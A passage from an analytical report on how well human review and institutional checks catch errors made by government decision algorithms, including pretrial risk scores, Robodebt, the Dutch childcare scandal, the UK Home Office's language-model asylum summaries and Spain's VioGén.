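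In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the rate of mistakes did not change. This is good evidence against a large improvement, but not a small one. For new crimes, a simple calculation from the published counts gives a range from about nine fewer mistakes in 100 cases to about six more. The score moved only about six decisions in 100 towards the tool's recommendation, so even if every change had been right, a trial of this size could easily have missed the improvement.

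Different judges might also have produced a different result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate additional judges with various biases in how they respond to a score, to see how far these biases would shift the trial's estimated effect. The simulation cannot show how real judges elsewhere behave, but it is a reason not to attribute one county's average effect to the tool alone.

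Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the tool used alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judges about missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because its recommendations were harsher. It recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants, while judges imposed it on about 25%. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model easily beat judges, but in a simulation that held either the jailing rate or the crime rate fixed. The Dane County tool could recommend stricter decisions than the judges made, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. The calculation of mistakes also treats a needless demand for bail as equal to a wrong release. Someone who thinks that preventing one assault justifies many needless demands could prefer the tool's recommendations. Imai and colleagues similarly say that the recommendations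 may be too severe unless a new crime is considered harmful enough.

### Which judges beat the algorithm?

Judges override tools far more often than the Polish job centre clerks, who did so in fewer than one case in 100. In Dane County, judges went against the recommendation in about a quarter of the cases where they saw it. According to *Judging Risk*, an article by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, a federal court found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from the pretrial services department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

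Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether such overrides improved pretrial decisions in one American city, using data that begin in October 2016. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Most judges' overrides were no better than random.

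The comparison accounts for some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or commit a crime. The researchers compare that with how many would have done so among the 80 defendants the algorithm considers safest. If that number is 12, the judge chose badly, regardless of how many defendants should have been released. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but releases more people than it recommends is not judged worse for doing so.

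The better judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm did not have, and less likely to overreact to striking events, such as a shocking recent crime. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. The finding fits the Colorado child protection trial, in which the teams that saw a score seem to have improved their decisions by using facts the score left out.

A court that wanted to let only the best 10% of judges override the tool would have trouble identifying them. Suppose a judge overrides 40 recommendations to jail somebody, and each released defendant has a 25% chance of misbehaving. Chance alone could easily produce anything from 5 to 15 failures, so one judge could look brilliant and another reckless even though they were equally skilled.

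### The tool Pennsylvania's judges ignored

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), by Dasha Pruss, describes a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania that most judges ignored altogether, instead of considering its advice and overriding it. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials in the state's criminal courts. Judges called the tool useless or a waste of time, but Pruss argues that they ignored it mainly because of how the courts and the state's sentencing commission worked, rather than because they distrusted algorithms.

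The commission had spent years revising the tool because the public and people within the justice system resisted it. The American Civil Liberties Union of Pennsylvania, for example, testified on the proposal in 2019. The version that reached judges did little more than recommend that they get more information about defendants with unusually high or low risk.

That information usually came from a pre-sentence report, for which an officer looks into the defendant's life and record. Counties differed in how often judges ordered these reports. A recommendation to order one adds nothing where judges already do so in nearly every serious case, and following it means changing the court's routine where judges rarely order them, perhaps because nobody has time to write them. The commission also had trouble getting information about the tool to judges at all, which made matters worse.

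Each concession to the critics may have been sensible, but together they left judges with little reason to consult the tool. Interviews with 23 people cannot show how often judges across the state used it, and Pruss had the support of a group that campaigns against life imprisonment without parole. Still, this explanation is more specific than saying that judges are stubborn. It can also be tested. If it is right, judges in a county that changed its practice on pre-sentence reports should use the tool more, even if their opinions of algorithms stayed the same.

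### Mistakes or other aims?

Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research, including the estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues, may have counted many decisions that reflected blame as errors of prediction, and so exaggerated what algorithms could achieve. Suppose a 19-year-old has a 40% risk of reoffending and a 45-year-old has a 20% risk. A judge who sends only the older man to prison has made a mistake if the sole aim is to prevent crime, but the decision may be right if the sentence should also reflect blame.

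The factors judges must consider by law sometimes differ from those a score measures. Imai and colleagues note that some American states tell judges to consider both missed court dates and new crimes before trial, while New York's law, when they wrote, covered only missed court dates. A New York judge who disregarded a high score for new crimes would have been following the law. In Dane County, judges also had to consider a defendant's ties to the community, and defence lawyers sometimes had information about those ties that the PSA lacked.

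Other aims are harder to defend. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would have behaved. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which presents Stevenson and Doleac's work on both states, blames the political pressure felt by judges who want to keep their jobs. A judge who jails a low-risk woman to avoid a hostile headline is pursuing an aim that the law does not recognise. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) looks at a more respectable concern, that judges may lose legitimacy if they rely on scores that misrepresent a defendant's risk.

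The results from Angelova and colleagues do not show how many overrides are mistakes. If a judge releases some defendants out of compassion, regardless of their risk, those overrides will look random when researchers count missed court dates and new crimes. But overreacting to striking events is hard to describe as a goal, so the difference between the best judges and the rest suggests that at least some of the overrides were errors.

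Asking judges to estimate the risk themselves before they see the score would be the most direct way to find out whether their leniency toward young defendants is deliberate. Suppose a judge releases 100 young defendants with high scores, and 40 of them reoffend. If the judge expected about 40 to reoffend, the leniency was deliberate, but if the judge expected only 10, it came at least partly from a bad prediction. The court could then argue with the first judge about what sentences are for, and show the second judge the actual reoffending figures.

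Written reasons are easier to collect, and Kentucky already requires them when judges depart from its default, but a judge can cite "youth" to justify almost any departure. Researchers can check whether the judge applies that reason consistently. In Virginia, judges showed more leniency to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score. Leniency toward young defendants could justify that gap only if the white defendants were younger, though another difference that the law allows judges to consider could also justify it.

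Judges may also know things that researchers do not, such as how a defendant behaved at the hearing. A trial in four Utah counties avoids much of this problem. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that Utah judges make the first release decision from paper files, without a live hearing, and that some of the files include the PSA. The researchers obtained the police affidavits and other materials that the judges saw. If two judges treat the same kind of file differently, they must have weighed the papers differently, had different aims or made a mistake, since neither saw the defendant in court.

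## How much do checks on the tool's output and on finished decisions catch?

A reviewer who corrects a tool's wrong outputs will usually also change some that were right, so checking can increase the number of wrong decisions. Whether it does depends on how accurate the tool is, how well the reviewer spots its mistakes, and how often the reviewer makes new ones. Public bodies seldom publish all three figures. For the asylum interview summaries that British officials now use, there is an error rate for the tool but none for the officials who rely on it.

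### Five checks on one payment

Maria's program proposes 720 euros, although her lack of childcare may entitle her to 900. Jonas can review the figure before he accepts it, and a colleague can countersign his decision. A quality team can draw a sample of finished decisions and read the files again. Maria can ask for an internal review and then appeal. Finally, an auditor from outside the municipality can study how the whole office decides. All of these are post-hoc checks, but they catch different errors:

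| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Official reviews the output | Output that contradicts the file | Facts that nobody collected |
| Colleague countersigns | Missing reasons, unusual amounts | Errors that the first official could not see either |
| Quality team samples decisions | Wrongful approvals and refusals, faults that keep recurring | Most individual errors, because most files are outside the sample |
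| Person affected appeals | Wrongful refusals and payments that are too low | Wrongful approvals, and refusals that people accept |
| Outsider audits the office | Faulty rules, biased selection, checks that do not work | Errors in decisions made before the audit report, unless the agency reopens them |

A countersignature catches fewer errors than an independent second check would. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposals are wrong and Jonas catches 30 of them. An equally good colleague who missed errors independently of him would catch 12 of the remaining 20. But she sees the same screen as Jonas, so if it doesn't show childcare, she may miss the same errors he did and catch only two.

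Checking a sample of finished decisions misses most individual errors. If 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and a quality team reads 20 of the 1,000 at random, it will find one wrong decision on average, and about one sample in three will contain none. Sampling is better at finding recurring faults, such as a standard letter that leaves out part of the calculation.

Appeals reach the cases that matter most to the people concerned, but their success rate is a poor measure of how often an office is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. Thirty of the 100 people wrongly refused appeal and win, while 90 of the other 900 appeal and lose. The success rate on appeal is 25%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong, and 70 wrongful refusals remain uncorrected.

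Appeals do not reveal wrongful grants of asylum, because nobody appeals against a decision in their own favour. In August and September 2025, a senior team at the Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, re-examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that 37 of the 47 rested on too little evidence and were therefore likely to be incorrect. Tuckett, the chief inspector of borders and immigration, calls this one limited exercise. Some of the 37 people may well have needed protection even though their files did not establish it.

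Outside auditors can examine both approvals and refusals, as well as the work of the other checkers, but they arrive late. Tuckett's inspectors read files on decisions made between January 2024 and June 2025, and the report came out in June 2026.

### When does a review do more good than harm?

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong and 950 are right. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones. On average, the reviewer corrects 30 outputs and spoils 28.5, leaving 48.5 wrong instead of 50. If each review takes ten minutes, the office spends about 167 hours on a net reduction of 1.5 errors.

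The general rule follows from the same steps. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. After the review, the share of wrong outputs is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

This is smaller than *e* only if:

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

Review helps only if the error rate times the detection rate exceeds the share of correct outputs times the spoiling rate. In the example, the reviewer catches errors in 3% of outputs (0.05 × 0.60) and spoils 2.85% (0.95 × 0.03), so the review only just helps. With this reviewer, the break-even error rate is about 4.8%.

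An improvement in the tool can therefore turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one:

| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Repaired | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 24 | 104 |
| 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 40 | 24 | 28.8 | 44.8 |
| 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 33.7 |

The table counts all errors equally, which may be unreasonable. With 40 wrong outputs, the reviewer introduces 1.2 errors for every one they correct. The review would still be worthwhile if the average error it removed did more than 1.2 times as much harm as the average error it added. This could happen if the tool's mistakes led to evictions and the reviewer's only delayed a payment.

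Some offices require a supervisor to approve every override. Officials will then correct fewer wrong outputs, but they will also overturn fewer right ones. If a tool gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, and the requirement lowers the share of wrong outputs corrected from 60% to 45% and the share of right outputs overturned from 3% to 0.5%, final errors fall from 48.5 to about 32. With a poor tool that gets 200 outputs wrong, the same changes raise final errors from 104 to 114. The requirement therefore suits an accurate tool better than one like the Polish profiling system, whose data were unreliable.

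Experiments that report only total scores don't show an office how many of a tool's wrong suggestions people catch and how many of its right ones they reject. The Delft participants' average score with the expert system could have come from people who caught 72% of its wrong suggestions and rejected none of the right ones, or from people who caught all of the wrong ones and rejected 28% of the right ones. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, the first group would improve the results and the second would make them far worse.

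To measure both rates, an office would have to re-examine the outputs its officials changed as well as a sample of those they accepted.

### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty of these restricted decisions made solely by automated means, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven asked for human involvement that was "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches share the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

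A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to get around, because an agency can add an official who signs everything. Green argues that giving officials discretion does not solve the problem, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. He cites a study of the London police in which officers thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges do often override risk scores, but typically in harmful ways.

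Green also doubts the measures meant to make human involvement meaningful. In experiments, explanations could increase people's trust in wrong recommendations, and seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its errors. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. Even people who do not follow a risk score may start to give risk more weight than other considerations without noticing.

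He also argues that when legislators believe in a safeguard that does not work, they approve tools they would otherwise reject, and agency leaders avoid blame for buying them. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers had put it into use. The detectives were what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, because they absorbed the blame for a system that others had chosen.

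Green finds the same problem in *State v. Loomis*, a case about a risk score called COMPAS. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing because they had discretion to disregard it. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can only improve sentences if it changes some of them, which leaves a court no reason to permit a score on condition that it changes nothing.

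### Institutional oversight

Green proposes that an agency justify a tool in two stages before using it. He does not want agencies to remove the official and let the algorithm decide.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the tool is appropriate. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the tool was, and Green's examples include police facial recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

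| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must test how they perform together as well as how accurate the algorithm is alone. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary people, then experiments with the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring after it goes into use.

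In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the report. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them, as American agencies already do when they make regulations.

This would mean that the municipality could let Maria's program calculate the reduction for earnings, which needs no discretion. The program could propose the 20% cut only if experiments showed that caseworkers made better decisions with the proposal than without it.

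### Can a weak reviewer still help?

A reviewer can improve a tool's results without being more accurate than the tool overall. If Jonas decided 1,000 claims on his own, he might get 100 wrong, twice as many as the program. He could still improve the program's results if he left the arithmetic alone and stepped in only when a claimant had told him something that the form did not ask about. This is one reply to Green, who argues that oversight is close to impossible because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than people and then ask those same people to find the algorithm's mistakes.

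The evidence is mixed. Child protection staff in Allegheny County and Colorado seem to have made up for some of the faults in their scores, but most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Some officials seem able to correct a tool's errors under some conditions, but most of the 41 policies rely on a stronger claim.

Green's critique also leaves out random samples and outside audits. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. He criticises reviews requested by the person affected too, because they come after the harm and depend on people knowing that they can ask. But random samples and outside audits are ways to find out whether Jonas's review works, and Green's own proposal needs something like them.

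The objection to Green's alternative is mostly practical. A municipality with a few hundred claims a year cannot run two rounds of experiments, and an approval procedure can also give official approval to a bad tool. Amsterdam did much of what Green recommends before it dropped Smart Check, and found it slow and expensive even for a large city. But the Participation Council, which opposed the experiment, could only advise. Under Green's second stage, a body that rejected the project could have stopped it before it scored any live applications.

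### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

*System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients of childcare benefits as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018, though other counts are higher. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some received fines as large as the alleged fraud.

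Staff reviewed the applications that the authority's risk model selected, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why an application had scored so high.

An official who isn't told why the system selected someone cannot check whether the selection was a mistake. If Jonas learns that the system flagged a mother because she seems to live at two addresses, he can look up the records, find that she moved in May and close the matter. If he learns only that she is high-risk, he has to search her whole file for something wrong, and he may take a missing signature as confirmation. He also cannot notice that the system is selecting people because of their nationality, as the Dutch system did.

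Giving a reason for each flag would probably have exposed the discrimination sooner, but it would not have prevented all the harm. The authority also read the law so strictly that parents who had failed to pay a small part of their childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. An official who reviewed such a file carefully would still have demanded all the money back.

Appeals did not correct this for years, because the highest administrative court accepted the strict reading until October 2019. An appeal catches errors in how an agency applied the law, but a court that shares the agency's misunderstanding will uphold the decision. Bouwmeester argues that such weaknesses in how parliament and the courts controlled the government partly explain why the scandal arose and lasted so long.

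### Robodebt and the missing payslips

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, left most of the checking to welfare recipients. The scheme compared their past payments with income tax records, and when the two seemed not to match, the government asked the recipient to explain. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, for instance by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients who did not reply or could not find their payslips could receive a debt that the system had calculated from average income.

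This calculation was wrong for anyone whose income varied during the year. For example, a man might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose his job and receive a benefit of 600 dollars a fortnight for the other half. His tax record would show 26,000 dollars for the year, which the calculation would spread evenly as 1,000 dollars in each of 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which he earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100, he would appear to have been overpaid 450 dollars in each of the 13 fortnights he received it, a debt of 5,850 dollars, when he actually owes nothing.

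Someone who receives a Robodebt letter knows better than any official when he lost his job, so asking him makes some sense. But to prove a mistake, he needs to see the calculation and to have kept the evidence. He may not know that the system has averaged his income, and the café that employed him four years ago may have closed. If he doesn't reply, the debt may be right, the letter may have gone to an old address, or he may have been too ill to deal with it. Robodebt could produce the same debt in each case.

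According to Bouwmeester, about 470,000 people faced wrongful debt collection. Some appealed successfully. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge such rulings in court, but it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not learn from them. The scheme lasted until 2020. If an agency corrects only the file of the person who won, even a good appeal system can fix an error like this only through hundreds of thousands of separate appeals.

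### Summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office uses two language-model tools in asylum cases. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer, and the other searches guidance on conditions in the claimant's country. Neither proposes a decision. But according to EIN, an immigration law information service, a legal opinion from March 2026 stressed that both write new text for the official to consider, rather than only organising existing sources.

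The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of the summariser in two offices in 2024. Officials with a summary reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than colleagues without one. Specialists compared the summaries with the transcripts and found that 9% were inaccurate or incomplete. A later check of a sample of decisions found similar quality in both groups.

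However, the specialists checked every summary before an official used it and removed the faulty 9%. The pilot therefore measured what happens when officials receive screened summaries, and it provides little evidence of how many faulty ones they would have noticed themselves.

An office that wants to save time can hardly keep this screening. If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, officials without the tool spent about 72 minutes on a transcript, so a specialist would probably need more than 23 minutes to check a summary against the transcript.

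The evidence on decision quality is also thin. Staff logged 334 cases with a summary and 95 without, and reviewed only some of the decisions. If they had reviewed every decision and about 60% had passed, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would still have been around 11 percentage points. The figures for time saved came from officials' own records, and the Home Office warned that the pilots were small and the offices were not representative. No official interviewed thought the summary had influenced a decision, but people often fail to notice such influence.

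The ministry put the summariser into use on 27 April 2026. The main safeguard described in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Alex Norris (2026), is that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. Quality checks on interviews and decisions also cover whether the official considered every document. If officials do read everything, a faulty summary should do limited harm, but it is then less clear how the summariser saves the 23 minutes. Some users said that the summary refreshed their memory of a case, which would be a harmless way to save time. Others may have read the transcript more quickly because they thought they knew what was in it. The pilot could not distinguish between these two explanations.

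*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the ministry checked 203 summaries from live use and that 45 failed, or 22%, compared with 9% in the pilot. If the 203 were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 17% and 28%. The comparison with the pilot is uncertain because the ministry has not published the marking form, and a summary might fail for something the pilot's specialists would have accepted.

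Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on ministers' letters and replies to freedom of information requests. It reports a higher error rate than in the pilot and says experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it has a motive to present the evidence unfavourably, but 0.3% is still a small sample. If the ministry draws it at random, it can be enough to estimate the error rate, but it does not protect claimants whose summaries go unchecked.

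According to Illingworth, claimants may correct the record of their interview but never see the summary, and nobody tells them that it exists. Suppose a woman says on page 31 of the transcript that police came looking for her brother after she fled, and the summary leaves this out. She would spot the omission at once if she could read the summary. Showing it to her before the decision would give the Home Office a check that takes none of its specialists' time, although she might need an interpreter or a lawyer. Unlike the recipients of Robodebt letters, she would not have to find old documents to show the mistake, because the transcript is already in the file.

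The inspectorate may now look at the tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it will publish updated evaluations.

### Checks on the asylum checkers

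The Home Office's ordinary quality checks matter more now that few people check the summaries. Specialists grade a sample of decisions from 1 to 5, and offices are supposed to achieve one of the top two grades in at least 75% of cases. Tuckett found that no core office met this target. His inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 received one of the top two grades. The Home Office's figure was 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two.

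Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists' grading. In some offices they did not, and where they did, they found only 38% of the assessments of decisions satisfactory. The rate was even lower the year before, when the summariser pilot took place. The pilot's finding that summaries did not affect decision quality therefore depends on graders whose assessments were usually found unsatisfactory when checked.

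The results also depend on what counts as a correct decision. According to *A quick one from me on the stats*, the Home Office counts grades 1 to 4 as correct, even though a grade 4 decision contains what the ministry calls a "fail error". Suppose 55 of 100 decisions get grade 1 or 2, 39 get grade 3 or 4, and 6 get grade 5. The ministry could describe 94% as correct, while an inspector using the internal target, which only grades 1 and 2 meet, would report that 45% fell short.

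These figures mostly cover decisions that officials made without the summariser, so they are not evidence against it. But they suggest that the existing checks are unlikely to reveal its effects. Tuckett also found no regular feedback from tribunal hearings to the officials whose decisions were under appeal. Some errors begin in the interview itself. Inspectors read files in which the interviewer had not explored important facts, and a summary of the interview cannot supply them.

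### Insight, software that checks human drafts

In the United States, the Social Security Administration uses software called Insight to check disability benefit decisions written by people. Insight reads the text and flags about 30 kinds of possible problem, according to *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a report on AI in American federal agencies. For example, a draft might cite a regulation that does not exist, or find that a woman cannot stand for long but refuse her benefits because she could work in a job that requires standing all day. The writer or judge looks at the flag and decides whether to change anything.

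Having a reviewer read only the drafts that software flags can leave fewer errors than having the reviewer read every draft. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and that a reviewer repairs 60% of the wrong drafts they read and spoils 3% of the right ones. Reading all 1,000 would repair 60 and spoil 27, leaving 67 errors. Now suppose that the software flags 150 drafts, 80 of them wrong, and the reviewer reads only those. The reviewer repairs 48 and spoils about 2, leaving 54 errors. Fewer errors remain, with less than a sixth of the reading, because the reviewer sees only 70 of the 900 right drafts and so has fewer chances to spoil one.

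The 20 wrong drafts that the software did not flag are now less likely to get a second look, and a judge who is used to seeing flags may take a clean screen as a sign that the draft is sound. Green describes this as a form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because a system gave no alert. It matters more for some errors than for others, since software that compares parts of a text can find a contradiction but not a false premise. If a judge wrongly disbelieves a claimant's account of her pain and then writes a consistent decision, the software may find nothing to flag.

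To test whether Insight improves decisions, the agency could hide its flags for a random group of drafts. Experts who do not know which group a case belongs to could then decide a sample of cases from each group again, including approvals. Counting flags or corrections would not be enough, because writers can learn to phrase a draft so that no flag appears.

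## What do training, procedure and working norms change?

Police in two American cities received predictions without a settled way to act on them, and researchers found no clear evidence that the predictions reduced crime. This supports the idea that the way an organisation builds a tool into its work shapes the tool's effect, but weak predictions could also explain the finding. Much of the other evidence on training, procedure and working norms comes from observation and interviews, which can show how these factors might matter but not how much.

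### Knowing what the tool leaves out

To notice a tool's error, an official usually needs to know a fact that the tool hasn't taken into account, and to know that it was left out. If Maria tells Jonas about her childcare, he may assume that the program has already allowed for it. A course on what information the program leaves out would correct him, but a course on how to fill in the screens would not.

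Gaps in police training can be fatal in Spain, where officers use a program called VioGén to assess the risk to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer answers questions such as whether the man used a weapon, and VioGén proposes a level of risk. An outside review, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, argues that the program gives too little weight to psychological violence. An officer who knew this would be more careful with a low score for a woman whose husband follows her and controls her money but has never hit her. But according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, critics complained that police officers seldom had any education in gender-based violence and that some relied blindly on the program.

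Officers also need the skill to obtain the facts. A New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), describes a woman called Luz who repeatedly received low scores because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. Her score rose to extreme after she worked with a specialist lawyer, apparently because she gave fuller answers rather than because the formula had improved.

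Some officials now have fewer chances to hear such facts. Kersing reports in *The Digital Welfare State* (2026) that the first contact between officials and claimants in Dutch welfare offices has moved from a meeting to an online form.

Staff who get little explanation of a tool may try to work it out for themselves. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, by Devansh Saxena and Shion Guha, cites research on Allegheny County's hotline staff, who were told little about how their risk score worked and made a shared game of learning more. Caseworkers at the agency Saxena and Guha studied had no training in thinking statistically about data and uncertainty. Without such training, a caseworker may read "low risk" as "safe", but in Spain about 14% of women with a low score later reported further harm.

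Training that only makes officers warier of the tool will not help much. Suppose 14 of 100 women with low scores will be attacked again, and officers raise 20 of the 100 scores. Officers who choose at random will raise the scores of about three of the 14 women. If training helps them raise eight of the 14, it has taught them something about the tool's errors.

None of these accounts compares trained officials with untrained ones, so they don't show which kind of training would achieve this. In the experiments Green reviewed, training reduced automation bias but didn't eliminate it. Spanish police held training sessions in 2025 for a revised version of VioGén, but comparing decisions before and after would mix the effects of the training and the new scores. Training a random half of police stations a few months early would separate the two.

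### Chicago's list of 426 people

An official who understands a prediction still needs to know what to do with it. In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. The model behind the list estimated a person's risk of being killed, rather than of killing someone, from how often the police had arrested that person with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of such a victim.

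The department left commanders to decide how to respond. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts. They also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders were supposed to account for their use of the list. Nobody mentioned the list in 33 of the presentations, and presenters only briefly acknowledged it in six more. Most districts simply told officers to contact the people on the list, by visiting them or talking to them if they happened to see them. In one district, the commander or her representative visited people with someone from a non-profit that coordinated services, and warned them that they were in danger.

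The department refused to choose people for the list at random, so the researchers compared those on it with similar people who were not. Over the next year, those on the list were about 50% more likely to have a recorded contact with the police. They were not significantly less likely to be victims of a shooting or a homicide. Police arrested nine people on the list for a shooting, compared with five in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, being on the list made such an arrest 2.9 times as likely.

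The department said these arrests happened because police looked at the list for possible suspects when there was a shooting. If that is right, officers used a prediction about likely victims to find likely offenders, because nobody had told them more clearly what to use it for.

But the list may not have caused the extra arrests. Before sending it out, headquarters staff changed the model's selection, partly based on police intelligence. If they added people they already suspected of violence, those people might have been arrested more often anyway. The researchers could adjust for arrest records and risk scores, but not for suspicions that were not in the data.

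Better instructions could not have protected many of the city's homicide victims either, unless they also stopped people on the list from killing others. Only three of the 405 people killed that year were on the list. The model did identify people in unusual danger, since about 0.7% of those on the list died by homicide within a year, compared with 0.003% of residents without a criminal record.

### Two police commands in Shreveport

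Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a randomised trial of predictive policing in 2012. RAND, the research organisation behind the Chicago study, describes it in *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014). The police matched six districts in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to receive maps of the blocks where a statistical model predicted property crime in the coming month. The other three districts used ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had money for overtime patrols, so the trial tested whether the predictions guided patrols better than past crimes did.

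The plan also called for monthly meetings to agree on what officers should do in the marked blocks. These meetings never took place, and the two commands in charge of the districts with predictions developed different procedures:

| | Command 1 (two districts) | Command 2 (one district) |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | Two cars with two officers each, free from routine calls | Two cars with one officer each, who also answered calls |
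| Main targets | Minor offences that might precede property crime, and people with serious records or warrants | Drugs, truancy and people with warrants |
| Supervision | A sergeant dedicated to the project | A supervisor with other duties |
| Officer hours per district | 2,031 | 1,172 |

Overall, RAND found no statistical evidence that property crime fell more in the districts with predictions. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Even if the district with predictions had done better in all three pairs, chance would produce that result one time in eight.

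During the first four months, property crime in Command 1's districts fell by a statistically significant 35% relative to their control districts, while Command 2 saw no significant change. Both commands put in less effort as the trial went on. In the last three months, crime rose relative to the control districts, though not significantly.

Command 1's procedure may have caused the early fall, but the procedures were not assigned at random. Command 1 also used 73% more officer hours per district, and the extra patrols might have reduced crime even with an ordinary map. RAND also thinks the predictions may have added too little to what conventional maps showed. The predicted blocks changed so little over time that the police decided to run the model monthly instead of weekly.

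### When a score triggers protection

In Spain, each VioGén risk level brings compulsory protection measures, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén* (2025). Women with low scores mainly get follow-up calls. Those with higher scores may get police patrols near their homes, and those at extreme risk may get round-the-clock protection.

VioGén is officially an advisory tool. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' guide for police, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the assessment as an aid to the professional who makes the decision. Officers are taught that they can overrule the score when the evidence calls for it, but officials told the New York Times that officers accept it about 95% of the time.

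The score can also influence people outside the police. In 2016 Stefany González Escarraman reported that her husband had punched and choked her, and VioGén rated her risk as negligible. A judge, who could have checked the police assessment independently, refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. About a month later he killed her. In 2020 her family won a case against the state for failing to assess the risk properly.

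Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before they see the software's. This would reveal influence that an override rate misses. Suppose officers who judge first disagree with VioGén in 20 of 100 cases, but keep their own view in only five after seeing the score. An ordinary log would show 95% agreement and none of the 15 changes of mind. Some of those changes may be improvements, since a young officer could well learn something from the score. To find out, the police would have to compare what later happened to the women.

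### Deaths after low scores

Between 2007 and 2024, current or former partners killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. The interior ministry declined to disclose their scores, but judicial reports give the scores of 98 women who were later killed, 55 of whom had a negligible or low score.

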